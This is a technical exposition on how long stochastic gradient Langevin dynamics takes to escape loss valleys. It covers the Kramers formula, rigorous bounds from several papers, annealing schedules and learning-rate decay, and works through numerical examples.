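The exact reverse path takes infinitely long because the gradient vanishes at both ends, but a path can come close to the minimum action in a short time. On the two-valley loss with h = 1, the minimum action for a climb from x = −1 to the pass is 2. A climb at constant speed has an action of 2.10 if it takes 0.9 units of time, and 6.06 if it takes only 0.1 units. At T = 0.1, the faster of these climbs is over 600 million times less likely than the minimum-action path.

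Freidlin and Wentzell's theory gives only the exponent, not the factor in front, but it applies to a wide range of noisy systems, including those whose drift is not the gradient of any loss. Azizian and colleagues adapt it to SGD with discrete steps, building on work by Yuri Kifer.

### Many weights and several valleys

When w has d components, the curvatures at a point are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a typical pass one eigenvalue λ is negative and the others are positive. With det for the product of all eigenvalues, the formula becomes

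τ ≈ (2π/|λ|) · √(|det Hessian at the pass| / det Hessian at the minimum) · exp(barrier/T)

Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof in more than one dimension in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes I* (2004). They treat the landscape like an electrical capacitor and show that the mean crossing time is the Gibbs weight of the starting valley divided by a capacity. In one dimension, the inner integral above gives the weight and the outer one gives the inverse of the capacity. In higher dimensions, the capacity is the smallest value an energy integral takes over a set of functions. Any function in the set gives an upper bound, and restricting the integral to a small box around the pass gives a lower bound. The two bounds agree as T tends to zero.

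They also explain why some older formulas contain π where theirs has 2π. An iterate that reaches the top of the pass falls back about half the time, so the mean time to reach the top, and thus escape the basin, is half the mean time to cross into the other valley.

If several passes lead out of a valley, their escape rates add (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020, *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*). A thousand equal passes make escape a thousand times faster than one would, which at T = 0.1 is the same effect as lowering a single barrier by 0.69. Xie and colleagues state the Kramers formula for SGLD with one escape path, assuming a low temperature, near-equilibrium within the valley and a loss that is quadratic near the minimum and the pass. In their version for minibatch noise, the curvatures also appear in the exponent.

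Neural networks often violate the quadratic assumption. Huang and Deng describe Hessians with many eigenvalues close to zero. The formula fails when an eigenvalue is exactly zero, because it gives a prefactor of zero or infinity. Berglund shows how to correct the prefactor using higher-order terms of the loss. In one example, where a pass is about to split into two, the prefactor becomes proportional to T^(1/4). The exponential still contains the full barrier.

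With more than two valleys, the mean crossing time can differ greatly from the typical one. Berglund's example has three valleys in a row. Suppose their minima are at heights −1, 0 and −2, with a pass of height 2 between the first and second valleys and one of height 1 between the second and third. At T = 0.1, leaving out the prefactors, an iterate that starts in the middle valley leaves after about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 units of time, nearly always for the third valley. With a chance of about 1 in 22,000, it enters the first valley instead and stays there for about e³⁰ ≈ 10¹³ units. These rare cases raise the mean time to reach the third valley to about e²⁰, or 490 million.

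The formula also shows why the iterate spends more time in deep valleys in the long run. In the earlier landscape, with barriers of 2 from the west and 3 from the east, crossing takes about exp(2/T) eastwards and exp(3/T) westwards. If the valleys have the same shape, the iterate spends exp(1/T) times as long in the east, the same ratio as in the Gibbs distribution. A single jump can still take the iterate to a worse minimum.

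The westward barrier hardly affects the mixing time. Gayrard, Bovier and Klein (2005), in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes II*, prove that the slowest rates at which the diffusion approaches its long-run distribution are, to leading order, the inverses of the mean exit times. In this landscape the relevant exit is from the shallower western valley, so mixing takes about exp(2/T). This is why the constants of Raginsky and colleagues depend exponentially on the inverse temperature.

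### How dimension slows the crossing

Adding d − 1 more weights to the two-valley loss, each contributing (m/2) times its square, leaves the barrier at h. The new curvatures are the same at the pass and at the minima, so they cancel in the formula. Because x moves independently of the other weights, the crossing at a fixed temperature takes just as long with a million weights as with one.

The dimension d matters when we require the iterate to stay close to the minimum. The noise floor is about Td/m, so keeping the expected squared distance below ε² requires T below about mε²/d. The crossing time is then at least of order exp(hd/(mε²)). With h = m = 1 and ε² = 0.5, the limit on T for ten weights is 0.05, where the mean crossing time is 540 million units. For twenty weights the limit is 0.025, and the mean crossing time is about 2.6·10¹⁷ units.

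The stay of length exp(d) in the theorem of Tzen and colleagues has the same origin. For the diffusion, the theorem requires an inverse temperature proportional to (d + log(stay))/ε², leaving out the failure probability and the curvature. A stay of length exp(d) makes the logarithm equal to d, so it only doubles the required inverse temperature. Precision in d dimensions already requires a temperature low enough for an exponentially long stay.

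On other losses, the crossing time can grow exponentially with d even at a fixed temperature and barrier. If 100 directions are each 20% more curved at the pass than at the minimum, the square root in the formula multiplies the crossing time by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, because the parameters are less likely to reach a narrow pass. If these directions are instead 20% more curved at the minimum, the crossing is about 9,100 times faster.

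### Crossing with steps of 1/t

Zhao's schedule of 1/t steps keeps the temperature at 1/2, so the Kramers formula gives a crossing time of τ ≈ (1.11/h)·exp(2h) for the two-valley loss. For h = 2, 3 and 5, τ is about 30, 149 and 4,900 units of elapsed time.

The iterate takes far more steps to accumulate this much elapsed time than it would with constant steps. Near a minimum the curvature is 8h, so starting at t = 1 would make the first steps unstable. Suppose instead that the count starts at t₀ = 1,000, and let N = n/t₀ be the factor by which it has grown at step n. The elapsed time is then about log N. Because the crossing time is roughly exponentially distributed, the chance of a jump by step n is

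1 − exp(−(log N)/τ) = 1 − N^(−1/τ)

This chance reaches one half when N = 2^τ.

| Barrier h | τ | Chance of a jump by N = 1,000 | Chance by N = 1,000,000 | Median N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20% | 37% | 10⁹ |
| 3 | 149 | 4.5% | 8.8% | 10⁴⁵ |
| 5 | 4,900 | 0.14% | 0.28% | 10¹⁴⁷³ |

The median number of steps is exponential in τ, which is exponential in h, so it is doubly exponential in the barrier. An exponentially long run therefore does not guarantee a jump. For h = 5, even a run with N = e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number, has an elapsed time of only 100 and a 2% chance of a jump. For h = 2, the iterate may well cross during a run of ordinary length, whereas Zhao's argument implies that it would stay near the first minimum.

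These figures are sensitive to small errors in τ. For h = 2, the double integral gives τ ≈ 35 instead of 30, which raises the median N from 1.3 billion to about 27 billion. The mean number of steps is even less informative, because whenever τ is greater than 1, the chance of not having jumped falls so slowly with N that the mean is infinite.

The iterate does cross eventually. In *Non-asymptotic convergence analysis for the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, Durmus and Moulines (2015) show that with shrinking steps and under mild conditions, the distribution of the iterate converges to the Gibbs distribution even when the loss has several minima. Their bound on the remaining distance contains a term κ^Γ, where κ is a constant below 1 and Γ is the elapsed time. With steps of 1/t, this term shrinks only like a power of the number of steps N, and when the barriers are high, κ is so close to 1 that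 the exponent is tiny.

The wait is long because the steps shrink, not because of the temperature. If every step stayed at 0.001, the size of the first step in this example, noisy gradient descent at the same temperature of 1/2 would cross the barrier of h = 5 after about 4.9 million steps on average.

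## Injected noise on a training loss with many minima

The Kramers formula requires the height of the pass and the curvatures at the minimum and the pass. We seldom know these for a neural network's training loss, which may also have many passes. General theorems avoid this problem because they hold for any loss that satisfies a few broad conditions. Zhao cites Raginsky and colleagues and Tzen and colleagues for the claim that the iterate takes exponentially long to jump from one local minimum to another. Zhao also cites Zhang and colleagues for the claim that it enters the first "good" local minimum in polynomial time.

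All three papers analyse the Langevin update at a constant step size and temperature. Tzen and colleagues bound how long the iterate stays near one minimum, Zhang and colleagues bound the time it takes to first reach a target set (the hitting time), and Raginsky and colleagues bound the time until the average loss is close to the global minimum.

### Empirical and population risk

The average loss F(w) on the n training examples is also called the empirical risk. The population risk R(w) is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Training lowers F, but the goal is a low R. If a classifier is wrong half the time, its error rate on 100 random examples typically differs from the true rate by 0.05, and on 10,000 examples by 0.005. These deviations vary with w and cause the small dips in the curve that Zhang and colleagues plot for 5,000 examples.

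Raginsky and colleagues and Tzen and colleagues both assume an inward pull far from the origin, in the form ⟨w, ∇F(w)⟩ ≥ κ‖w‖² − b for some positive κ and b. All points with zero gradient then lie within √(b/κ) of the origin, but there can be any number of them. Adding weight decay, a penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖², ensures this condition holds if the slope of the original loss never exceeds some ℓ. The points then lie within ℓ/γ of the origin, which is 100 for ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.01.

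### How long the iterate stays

Tzen and colleagues consider a local minimum w* of the empirical risk where the curvature is at least m in every direction. They measure distance from w* in a norm weighted by the Hessian, so that a distance of ε corresponds to a height of about ε²/2 above the minimum. The iterate starts within distance r. The recurrence time is (2/m)·log(8r/ε), and the escape time is the recurrence time plus a stay S, which we can choose freely. If the temperature and the step size are low enough for the chosen S, then with probability at least 1 − δ at least one of these statements is true:

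- At some elapsed time s before the recurrence time, the iterate is at least (ε + r·exp(−ms))/2 away from w*.
- At every step between the recurrence time and the escape time, the iterate is within ε + r·exp(−ms) of w*.

For m = 1, r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the recurrence time is 13.4 units in any dimension. The theorem must allow for early departure because the starting point may belong to another basin. If the iterate starts within ε/8 of w*, the recurrence time is zero and the iterate is too close to w* for the first statement to hold, so it must stay.

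The proof starts by linearising the gradient. Let y = w − w*, and let H be the Hessian at w*. The gradient is Hy plus an error of at most (L/2)‖y‖², where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes. Then y is the sum of the decaying starting displacement, the accumulated Gaussian noise, and the accumulated linearisation errors. While the iterate stays near w*, the accumulated errors are at most a multiple of ε². For small ε this is well below ε, so only the Gaussian part can carry the iterate away.

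To bound the largest value of the Gaussian part, we have to deal with the fact that old noise keeps decaying. Within each of the proof's stretches of length 1/(2M), the decay changes distances by at most a factor of √e, so the authors can replace the Gaussian part by a martingale, a process whose expected future value equals its present value. Doob's inequality bounds the maximum of a martingale in terms of its value at the end of the stretch. Adding up the bounds for all stretches gives the requirement

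1/T ≥ (128/(3ε²)) · (d + log((2MS + 1)/δ))

for the continuous diffusion. With d = 100, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a stay of 1,000 units requires an inverse temperature of about 479,000. A stay of a billion units requires about 538,000, which is only 12% more. The theorem is cautious, since at the first of these temperatures the iterate is typically 0.014 from the minimum, a seventh of the permitted distance.

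The theorem also requires smaller steps for a longer stay. Its proof extends the result from the diffusion to the discrete update by comparing the probabilities of whole paths. After K steps of size a, the bound on the squared difference between the two path distributions is proportional to K·a², or the elapsed time multiplied by a. For a stay of length S, the permitted step therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/S once S is large, and the number of steps grows like S². For a stay of length exp(d), the step size must be of order exp(−d) or smaller. At a fixed step size, the theorem covers only a limited elapsed time.

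Tzen and colleagues write that the iterate will remain near the minimum for an exponentially long time "before transiting" to another basin. They prove only that it remains there, since they give no lower bound on the probability that it leaves.

The theorem is also hard to apply to Zhao's schedule, where the temperature stays at 1/2. For d = 100, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, even a stay of one unit requires ε to be at least 47, and the loss would have to be nearly quadratic out to that distance, although the noise floor is at a distance of only about 7.

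A second theorem in the same paper relates the run to the population risk. With high probability, either the iterate strays early or R(w*) exceeds the lowest empirical risk seen between the recurrence and escape times by at most a multiple of √(d·log(n)/n). The theorem requires at least on the order of d·log d examples, which is about 14 million for a million weights. It also requires the population risk to have clearly non-zero curvature in every direction wherever its gradient is small. Large networks usually violate both conditions.

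### How soon the iterate finds a reasonable minimum

Zhang and colleagues start their algorithm at a uniformly random point of a bounded region and cancel any step that leaves the region or is unusually long. They bound the time until the iterate hits a target set, such as the set of approximate local minima. Their main tool is the restricted Cheeger constant.

Let V be the set of points outside the target, let A be any part of V, and consider a shell of thickness s around A. The restricted Cheeger constant is the smallest value, over all choices of A, of the shell's Gibbs probability divided by s times the Gibbs probability of A, as s tends to zero. If the constant is tiny, some region A holds a lot of probability but has very little at its boundary, so an iterate inside A rarely gets out.

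On the two-valley loss (x² − 1)² at T = 0.1, the constant depends strongly on the target. If the target is a neighbourhood of the eastern minimum, the worst region A is everything west of the pass, and the constant is about 0.00016 because the iterate cannot quickly leave the western valley. If the target includes all points within 0.3 of either minimum, the worst A is a short interval around the pass, and the constant is about 8 because the iterate quickly leaves the pass for one valley or the other.

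The number of steps to hit the target is at most a polynomial in the dimension, the inverse temperature and the smoothness of the loss, divided by the fourth power of the constant when the constant is below 1. For the eastern target, this division alone multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁵, while the mean crossing time is about 24,000 units. The bound is therefore very loose when the barrier is high, but useful when the constant is not small.

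To show that the constant is not small, the authors choose a direction field φ, with vectors of length at most 1, and imagine shifting every point of A slightly along −φ. The constant is at least the smallest value over V of

⟨φ(w), ∇F(w)⟩/T − div φ(w)

where the divergence div φ is the sum of the derivatives ∂φᵢ/∂wᵢ. Suppose that the target is the set of points where the gradient's norm is below ε, and let φ = ∇F/G, where G is the steepest slope. Outside the target, the first term is at least ε²/(GT). The divergence is at most L₁/G, where L₁ bounds the sum of the absolute curvatures. If T is at most ε²/(2L₁), the constant is therefore at least ε²/(2GT), however many valleys the loss has.

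If the target excludes saddle points, this field does not work near them, because the gradient vanishes at a saddle point. The paper adds a second component to φ, the projection of the gradient onto the directions of negative curvature. This component's divergence is negative near the saddle point, which makes the bound positive. An approximate local minimum is a point where the gradient's norm is below ε and no curvature is below −√ε. At a low enough temperature, the constant for the set of these points is at least √ε/(8G(2G + 1)).

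The same constant explains how noise gets the iterate out of dips that exist only in the empirical risk. If F and R differ by at most ν everywhere, swapping them changes the constant by at most a factor of exp(2ν/T). At T = ν this factor is 7.4 and its fourth power is about 3,000, and neither depends on the dimension. A polynomial bound for R therefore gives a polynomial bound for F, where the target is the set of approximate local minima of R.

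We can also see this from the height of the barriers. Suppose F has a dip where R has none, so that R falls all the way along some path out of the dip. At every point on this path, F is at most R + ν, and R is at most its starting value, which is at most ν above the starting value of F. The barrier is therefore at most 2ν. If T is at least ν, the barrier is at most 2T, and the exponential factor in the Kramers formula is at most e².

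The temperature also cannot be too high, or the noise would keep the iterate from getting close to the minima of R. Both requirements can hold only if the gap ν is at most of order ε². Making ε ten times smaller thus requires a gap a hundred times smaller, which takes 10,000 times as many examples if the gap shrinks like 1/√n.

Zhang and colleagues apply the theory to linear classifiers trained directly on their error rate. The empirical error rate is a step function with zero gradient almost everywhere, so they smooth it by averaging over small random shifts of w. The labels are noisy near the true decision boundary and become more reliable further away. Given on the order of d⁴/ε⁴ examples, the algorithm takes polynomial time to reach an error rate within ε of the best. The best earlier result of this kind required the probability of a wrong label to be at most 1.8 in a million at every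 point, while theirs allows any constant probability below one half.

For neural networks, the condition on ν is a serious restriction, and the paper states that its analysis does not cover models with more parameters than they need. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly and still have a population risk of, say, 0.5. Then ν and the required temperature are both at least 0.5. In a quadratic bowl with a million weights, the average excess loss at a temperature of 0.5 is 250,000.

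The "good" minimum in Zhao's summary is also only an approximate local minimum of the population risk, so it may still be poor. Zhang and colleagues mention Gaussian mixture models, whose population risk has many bad local minima, and leave open how to avoid them.

### Shrinking steps, saddle points and visits to every region

Chen, Du and Tong bound hitting times without the Cheeger constant and allow step sizes proportional to t^(−α), with 0 ≤ α < 1. They first bound the elapsed time needed to reach a small gradient, then convert that bound into a number of steps. If the iterate needs 1,000 units of elapsed time and the first step has size 1, it takes 1,000 steps at α = 0, 250,000 at α = 0.5 and about 10²⁰ at α = 0.9. With Zhao's step sizes of 1/t, it would take about 10⁴³⁴ steps.

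The polynomial hitting times therefore do not generally carry over to Zhao's schedule, except in a single bowl with enough curvature, because the required elapsed time there grows only logarithmically with the starting distance.

Saddle points cause much less delay than barriers. Chen, Du and Tong illustrate this with the loss F(w) = wᵀHw, where H has a negative eigenvalue −λ and the iterate starts exactly at the saddle. Noise pushes the iterate slightly off the saddle, and the downhill force then amplifies the displacement exponentially. After log(2d)/(4λ) units of time, where d is the number of weights, the average loss is below its value at the saddle. With a million weights and λ = 0.1, this takes 36 units. The escape doesn't require a rare run of uphill noise, so the time has no exponential factor.

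They also prove that the iterate eventually comes close to any given point, including the global minimum. The iterate keeps returning to a region of moderate loss, and after each return it has a chance of at least c of coming close to the given point. The theorem on staying has no such lower bound on the chance of moving.

The chance c is exponentially small in the dimension, because the noise must carry the iterate into one particular small ball. In 100 dimensions, a standard Gaussian vector falls within distance 1 of its mean with probability about 2·10⁻⁸⁰. The theorem proves that the iterate moves between basins, but its bound on the time has no practical use.

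### How soon the iterate reaches the global minimum

Raginsky and colleagues bound the time in terms of the spectral gap λ*. This is the smallest ratio of the average of ‖∇g‖² to the average of g², over all possible training sets and all functions g whose average is zero. All averages are under the Gibbs distribution.

On a loss with two valleys, the ratio is tiny if g is −1 in the west valley and 1 in the east valley, and changes sign near the pass. This is because the gradient of g is non-zero only near the pass, where the Gibbs probability is tiny. For (x² − 1)² at T = 0.1, λ* is about 0.0008, compared with 80 for a single parabola that matches one of the valleys.

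The main theorem bounds the expected population risk above its minimum by three terms. Write β for the inverse temperature 1/T. Without constants and logarithms, and with the exact gradient at every step, the terms are

β(β + d)²·ε/λ*, (β + d)²/(λ*·n) and d/β

The first measures how far the iterate is from the Gibbs distribution, the second how much that distribution depends on the particular training set, and the third how much the noise itself adds to the loss. The number of steps is of order β(β + d)/(λ*·ε⁴), and the step size is at most (ε/log(1/ε))⁴, which is 3.6·10⁻⁶ for ε = 0.1. If minibatches replace the exact gradient, the authors suggest that each batch contain at least as many examples as there are steps in a unit of elapsed time, or about 281,000 for the same ε.

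The number of steps is polynomial in 1/λ*, but 1/λ* can be exponentially large. The paper's general estimate for it is of order exp(d + β), with constants left out of the exponent. The paper then suggests an inverse temperature proportional to log n. With this choice, the excess risk falls only as 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples. The number of steps is still exponential in d.

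They call the estimate very conservative, and its dependence on d is far too pessimistic for many losses. For instance, adding independent weights with quadratic losses to the two-valley example changes neither λ* nor the crossing time.

An upper bound of this kind cannot show that the iterate *needs* exponentially long, although Zhao cites it for that claim. The lower bounds come from work on exit times by Bovier and colleagues, which the paper cites. The theorem adds that the iterate does cross between valleys within the stated time.

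*Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lowered the bound on the number of steps with exact gradients from order d/(λ*ε⁴) to d/(λε), where λ is the corresponding gap for the discrete update. At ε = 0.01, the change from ε⁴ to ε reduces the bound by a factor of a million. The earlier proof compares the update with the diffusion throughout the run, and the error between them accumulates. Xu and colleagues instead show that the discrete update approaches its own long-run distribution. The average loss under this distribution differs from the average under the Gibbs distribution by an amount that is proportional to the step size and does not grow with time.

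The gap λ is proportional to ρ^d, where d is the dimension and ρ is some constant below 1. With ρ = 0.9 and a thousand weights, ρ^d is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The new proof improves the dependence on the precision ε, but the exponential dependence on the dimension remains. With minibatches, the bound depends more strongly on the gap, since the number of gradient evaluations is bounded by a quantity of order d⁷/(λ⁵ε⁵).

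### Barrier divided by temperature

The theorems are compatible because they cover different ratios of barrier to temperature. In the result of Tzen and colleagues, the iterate must climb about ε²/2 to leave the permitted ball. Their condition on the temperature T requires this height to be at least 21T·(d + log((2MS + 1)/δ)). By the Kramers formula, a barrier of about T·log S would be roughly enough for a stay of length S, so their requirement is stricter than necessary.

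| Source | What the theorem bounds | Barrier relative to temperature | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tzen and colleagues | Stay near one minimum | At least 21·(d + log S) | At least S, which can be exponential in d |
| Zhang and colleagues | First visit to an approximate local minimum of R | At most 2 for dips found only in F | At most polynomial |
| Raginsky and colleagues, Xu and colleagues | Time until the average loss is near its minimum | Any | At most polynomial in the inverse spectral gap |

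The time needed to cross a barrier depends on T as well as on the loss. For example, a loss might have two valleys separated by a barrier of height 3, with ripples of height 0.1 on their slopes. At T = 0.1, the exponential factor in the crossing time is 2.7 for a ripple and about 10¹³ for the barrier between the valleys, so the iterate passes easily over the ripples but stays in its valley. The factor for a ripple rises to 22,000 at T = 0.01, while the factor for the large barrier falls to 20 at T = 1.

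This matters for Zhao's schedule because his F is the sum of the losses over the training examples rather than their average. A temperature of 1/2 for the sum corresponds to 1/(2n) for the average. With 50,000 examples, the temperature for the average is 0.00001, so a barrier of 0.001 in the average loss is 100 times the temperature. Switching from the average to the sum also multiplies the elapsed time by n, but that is negligible next to the factor of e¹⁰⁰ from the barrier. Barriers of 0.00001 or less hardly slow the iterate.

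### Fast mixing within a valley

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) explains a result by Balasubramanian and colleagues that describes more precisely how the iterate is distributed before it crosses to another valley. The result bounds the relative Fisher information, which is the average of ‖∇log(p/π)‖², where p is the density of the iterate and π the Gibbs density. Even on a loss with several valleys, this quantity falls below ε in a time of order d²/ε² for the distribution averaged over the run.

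The Fisher information can be small even when the valleys have the wrong probabilities. Suppose two valleys should each have probability 1/2, but the iterate is in the west valley with probability 0.9. The ratio p/π is then 1.8 throughout the west valley and 0.2 throughout the east. Its logarithm changes only near the pass, where there is almost no probability, so the Fisher information is close to zero. The result therefore guarantees only that the samples are accurate within each valley. This is still stronger than a guarantee about a hitting time, because it describes the whole distribution within a valley and not just one visit.

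If we can choose the starting points, we can give the valleys the right probabilities without any crossing between them. *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (Koehler, Lee and Vuong, 2024) starts the diffusion from a random sample in a set drawn from the target distribution. With k valleys, the diffusion has k − 1 very slow rates, which describe the exchange of probability between valleys, while the next rate can be fast. A set of about k/ε² samples, up to a logarithmic factor, has nearly the right share in each valley, so little probability has to move between them. If the diffusion mixes well within each valley, it then gets within ε of the target in polynomial time.

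Earlier work needed a number of samples exponential in k. The new sample count is optimal up to the logarithmic factor, since any method needs about k/ε² samples to estimate the shares of k valleys. The method suits generative models, where the training data are samples from the target, but in network training the target is a distribution over weights, and we have no samples from it to start with.

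*Weak Poincaré Inequalities, Simulated Annealing, and Sampling from Spherical Spin Glasses* (2024) proves a similar guarantee in a different way. A Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of every function g by a constant times the average of ‖∇g‖², and the smallest such constant is the inverse of the spectral gap. If two valleys are disconnected, no finite constant works. A weak Poincaré inequality allows an extra error term, and for the proof it has to hold only for the functions that arise during the run. If the starting distribution has the right share in each valley, these functions never differ much between the valleys. Other methods vary the temperature to move between valleys. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) and *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) prove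 polynomial bounds for such methods under suitable conditions.

Some non-convex losses have a spectral gap that is not exponentially small. In *Optimization, Isoperimetric Inequalities, and Sampling via Lyapunov Potentials*, Chen and Sridharan (2024) consider losses on which noiseless continuous-time gradient descent reaches a global minimum from every starting point. They describe this convergence with a Lyapunov potential, a function Φ(w) that decreases along the descent path at a rate that depends on the excess loss. Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, for example, Φ can be the loss itself.

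They use the same Φ to prove a Poincaré inequality for the Gibbs distribution when the inverse temperature is at least of order d. The Poincaré constant is roughly the temperature plus the constant for a neighbourhood of the global minima. If the neighbourhood's constant is polynomial, sampling takes polynomial time from any starting point. Standard methods had given constants exponential in d for non-convex losses of this kind.

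If gradient descent fails from some set B of starting points, which may include saddle points or poor local minima, Chen and Sridharan obtain a weak Poincaré inequality whose error is proportional to the Gibbs probability of B. In the landscape with valleys at heights 1 and 0 and a pass at height 3, B is essentially the western basin. At T = 0.1 its probability is about 0.00005 if the valleys have the same shape. An iterate that starts with the Gibbs distribution of the eastern valley is already that close to the full Gibbs distribution, but one that starts in the west needs about e²⁰, or 490 million, units of time to cross.

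## Lowering the noise during the run

When the barriers are high, no fixed temperature gives both fast crossings and a low noise floor. Annealing starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so that the iterate can jump between minima early and settle later. For a general loss, the cooling must be so slow to guarantee reaching a global minimum that the guarantee has little practical use. The cooling can be much faster for a sum of many small independent losses.

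### Logarithmic cooling

*Diffusions for global optimization* (Geman and Hwang, 1986) studies the Langevin diffusion with a temperature T(s) that falls over time s. *Diffusion for Global Optimization in R^n* (Chiang, Hwang and Sheu, 1987) proves that the diffusion converges in probability to the global minima if T(s) = C/(2·log s) and C is greater than a constant C₀ that depends on the loss.

Gelfand and Mitter extended this theorem to the discrete update in *Recursive stochastic algorithms for global optimization in R^d* (1990). At step k their schedule is

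a(k) = A/k and b(k)² = B/(k·log log k)

The temperature b²/(2a) is therefore B/(2A·log log k). The elapsed time s is about A·log k, so its logarithm is close to log log k, and the temperature falls like 1/log s, as in the diffusion. Gelfand and Mitter (1990), in *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in R^d*, state the condition as B/A > C₀, with the same C₀ as for the diffusion. They also require that the iterates do not drift off to infinity.

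The schedule still works when the gradient contains errors. In a version for bounded regions, Gelfand and Mitter, in *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, allow the variance of these errors to grow like k^γ for any γ < 1, provided their average shrinks fast enough. Each step multiplies the error by the step size A/k, so the error adds variance of order k^(γ−2), which becomes negligible next to b(k)².

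### Why faster cooling can trap the iterate

Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization*, describe the limit on the cooling speed in terms of the critical depth E*, the largest barrier on the way from any other local minimum to the global one. In the landscape with valleys at heights 1 and 0 and a pass at height 3, E* is 2, the climb from the higher valley to the pass. The climb of 3 from the eastern valley does not count, because that valley is the global minimum.

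If the temperature is E/log s, the probability that the loss is within any fixed distance of its minimum tends to 1 when E > E* but not when E < E*. Tang and Zhou credit the result for E > E* to Miclo (1992) and the result for E < E* to Holley and colleagues (1989).

The Kramers formula explains the threshold. Without its prefactor, the formula gives the escape rate from the western valley as exp(−E*/T) = s^(−E*/E) per unit of time. For E = 4 the rate is 1/√s, and its integral grows without limit, so the iterate eventually leaves. For E = 1 the rate is 1/s², and its integral from s = 10 onwards is 0.1, so an iterate still in the west at s = 10 has about a 10% chance of ever leaving.

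In Gelfand and Mitter's notation E is B/(2A), so the condition E > E* means B/A > 2E*, which is B/A > 4 in this landscape. With A = 1, their schedule differs from Zhao's 1/t schedule only by a factor of B/log log k in the noise variance. This factor changes extremely slowly, because log log k is 2.6 after a million steps and 5.4 after 10¹⁰⁰. With B = 5, the temperature is 0.95 after a million steps and takes about 10⁶⁴ steps to fall to Zhao's constant 1/2. In any run of realistic length, the schedule that provably finds the global minimum is therefore hotter than Zhao's.

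Tang and Zhou also bound the speed of convergence. Apart from an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent's size, the probability that the loss exceeds its minimum by more than δ is at most a constant times s to the power −min(δ/E, ½(1 − E*/E)). Their upper bound on the constant grows exponentially with the dimension. For E* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the best choice is E = 3, which gives an exponent of −1/6. Halving the bound then takes 64 times the elapsed time. With steps of 1/k, a run of a million steps would have to grow to 10³⁸⁴ steps. The theorem also allows steps of k^(−0.6), for which about 33,000 times as many steps are enough.

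Logarithmic cooling also takes exponentially long to reach a low temperature. Cooling to T takes exp(E/T) units of time, longer than the exp(E*/T) needed to cross the largest barrier at that temperature.

### Decaying the learning rate

Practitioners cool much faster than this. They usually lower the learning rate η, which multiplies both the gradient and its noise. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, model this as

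x(t+1) = x(t) − η·∇f(x(t)) + η·ξ(t)

with standard Gaussian ξ(t). Here a = b = η, so the temperature is η/2, and lowering the learning rate also lowers the temperature.

They consider losses that, after some rotation of the coordinates, are sums of functions of separate blocks, each with a bounded number of coordinates. For such losses they compare two ways of getting within ε of the minimum:

- With a fixed rate of order ε/d or less, there are losses and starting points for which the expected number of steps is exp(Ω(d)), meaning at least exponential in a constant times d.
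- With a rate that falls in equal decrements from a constant to order ε²/d, a number of steps polynomial in d/ε is enough to succeed with probability at least 2/3, under conditions on the blocks and on SGD itself.

The algorithm does not require the blocks or the rotation as input. Its guarantee does not contradict the threshold for logarithmic cooling, because it allows a chance of up to 1/3 that the run ends in the wrong place. Ten independent runs would all fail with probability at most 1 in 59,049.

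The noise floor sets the fixed rate at order ε/d, because the average excess loss in a quadratic bowl, dT/2, is now dη/4.

For the lower bound, Ozgul and colleagues start every coordinate at the bottom c of a poor valley with barrier Δ. They track W = exp((φ(y) − φ(c))/η), where y is one coordinate and φ its loss. W starts at 1 and rises by at most a constant times η per step on average while y is in the lower half of the valley. Unless a single noise value is exceptionally large, y can leave that half only after W reaches exp(Δ/(2η)), so leaving takes at least about that many steps. With η = Cε/d, this is exp(Δd/(2Cε)). The bound is conservative, since the exponent in the Kramers formula is 2Δ/η, four times as large.

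### One double-well coordinate

One test function is a sum of d copies of φ(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x. The 0.3x term makes one minimum 0.60 lower than the other. The poor minimum is at x = 0.96 with height 0.29, the pass is at x = 0.08 with height 1.01, and the global minimum is at x = −1.04 with height −0.31. The barrier is 0.72 from the poor minimum and 1.32 from the global minimum.

The table gives results from the Kramers formula and the Gibbs distribution at three fixed learning rates. The last column uses a quadratic approximation that accounts for the step size. At the highest rate, all the figures are rough, because the step size times the curvature at the global minimum is 1.15.

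| Learning rate | Mean steps to leave the poor valley | Long-run share in the poor valley | Average excess loss for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 570,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 7.7 |
| 0.08 | 910 million | 1 in 2.9 million | 3.1 |
| 0.04 | 1.1·10¹⁷ | 1 in 9·10¹² | 1.2 |

Suppose 100 coordinates all start in the poor valley and we want an excess loss of 1.2. At a fixed rate of 0.04, even one coordinate takes about 10¹⁷ steps to cross. At 0.13, the coordinates cross independently, and the last one arrives after about 2.9 million steps on average. Each then stays in the good valley for about 5 billion steps before crossing back. Once all the coordinates have crossed, we can lower the rate to 0.04 within a few thousand steps, and the iterate settles almost at once.

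A fixed rate of 0.08 works better than 0.04. All 100 coordinates cross in about 5 billion steps, and chance fluctuations then lower the excess loss from its average of 3.1 to 1.2 fairly soon. This takes more than a thousand times as many steps as the decaying rate, but far fewer than 10¹⁷. The lower bound of Ozgul and colleagues covers only fixed rates of order ε/d. Much larger fixed rates would also fail in high dimensions, because the chance that the loss fluctuates far below its average shrinks exponentially with d.

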